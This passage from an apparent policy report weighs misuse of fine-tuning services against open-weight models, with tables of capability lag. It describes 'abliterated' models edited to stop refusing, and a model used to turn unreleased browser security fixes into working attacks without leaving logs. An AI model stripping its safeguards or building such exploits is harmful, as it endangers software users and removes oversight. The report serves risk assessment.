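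A calculation with invented numbers shows how much misuse could stay hidden. Suppose that customers have trained 200,000 models on a service and that one in 10,000 is malicious, which makes 20. If each malicious model has a 5% chance of becoming public, and the cases are independent, the chance that none does is

$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

With 60 malicious models, the chance that none becomes public falls to about 5%. But if each has only a 1% chance of becoming public, all 60 would go unreported more than half the time. An absence of reports can therefore count against widespread misuse only if such cases are reasonably likely to become public.

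Misuse of fine-tuning services may nevertheless be rare. The people in the incidents above got help from a model without fine-tuning it, and others could download a model whose refusals someone had already removed. Anyone with those options has little reason to give a provider their payment details and a file of incriminating examples. If that is why misuse is rare, the services' safeguards have done little to prevent it.

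There is good evidence that unrestricted versions of open-weight models are available, but much less evidence about what people do with them. In a pilot test of how models respond to requests a terrorist might make, the Combating Terrorism Center at the US Military Academy found almost no guardrails in "abliterated" open-weight models, which someone has edited so that they no longer refuse. The test did not document terrorists using such models. The thousands of modified models on Hugging Face do not prove harmful use either, since people may also want unrestricted models for fiction or security research.

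Some open-weight models can be misused in certain ways without being modified. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused most openly malicious questions about hacking, but it never refused in ten tasks that required developing a working attack on software.

In October 2026, researchers at Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, used the model's successor, GLM-5.3, to study security fixes that Firefox's makers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model turned the fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page. A criminal could do the same on private hardware without leaving a log at any AI company.

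OpenAI and Anthropic could investigate the cases above because they had records of the conversations. The developer of a downloaded model has no such records, so the publicly known cases probably overstate the share of misuse that involves hosted models.

### How far open-weight models trail hosted ones

Comparison (c) is between a hosted model that customers can fine-tune and the open-weight models that actually exist, and much depends on which is more capable. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best hosted ones by an average of four months, or eight points on the index, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

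CAISI has found a longer lag. In April it estimated that the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. In July it judged GLM-5.2 to be about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which had come out six months before GLM-5.2. Estimates for computer security also vary.

| Source | Date | Abilities compared | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
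| CAISI, on DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | General | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| CAISI, on GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI, on GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Computer security | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI, on GLM-5.3 | October 2026 | Computer security | 6–7 months |

The choice of tests may explain part of the spread. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private questions. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, which raises a model's scores more than its ability on new tasks.

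CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 fit this explanation. GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% on GPQA, a public science exam, close to GPT-5.5's 95.5%. It scored 41.7% on PortBench, an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another language, compared with 78.0% for GPT-5.5. The two tests measure different skills, though, so GLM-5.2 may simply be weaker at programming.

Customers cannot fine-tune the best hosted models, so assessing an attacker with fine-tuning access requires a different comparison. The scores below come from Epoch AI's index in May 2026.

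| Model | Access | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro | Hosted, no fine-tuning | 159.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Hosted, fine-tuning through Google | 156.3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Open-weight | 151.6 |
| GPT-5 | Hosted, gated fine-tuning through Microsoft | 150.0 |
| o4-mini | Hosted, fine-tuning through Microsoft | 146.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Hosted, fine-tuning through Google | 146.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Open-weight | 140.8 |
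| GPT-4.1 | Hosted, fine-tuning through OpenAI and Microsoft | 137.6 |

Kimi K2.6 scored higher than every tunable hosted model in the table except Gemini 3.5 Flash. GPT-4.1 scored lower than gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI had released as an open-weight model nine months earlier. Claude 3 Haiku would presumably score lowest, since the newer Claude 3.5 Haiku scored only 127.6. Downloading a model therefore works better than fine-tuning one of these older hosted models, both for general purposes and for hacking.

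The exception is Gemini 3.5 Flash, which scored 4.7 points higher than Kimi K2.6, although the margins of error overlap. Its lead over open-weight models was probably brief. Another hosted model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had reached about the same score in February 2026. If open-weight models lagged by four months, Epoch AI's average, one would have matched that score in June, a month after Gemini 3.5 Flash came out. If they lagged by eight months, as CAISI estimated for DeepSeek V4 Pro, it would have taken until October.

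Averages like these can hide large differences on particular tasks. In the simulated attack on a company network, UK AISI and CAISI found that the open-weight Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. But the American models tested were the newest and strongest, which customers can generally prompt but not fine-tune.

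The age of the tunable model therefore matters a great deal in comparison (c). If Google keeps opening its models to fine-tuning within weeks of release, its customers will repeatedly be able to tune a more capable model than any they could download, until open-weight developers catch up.
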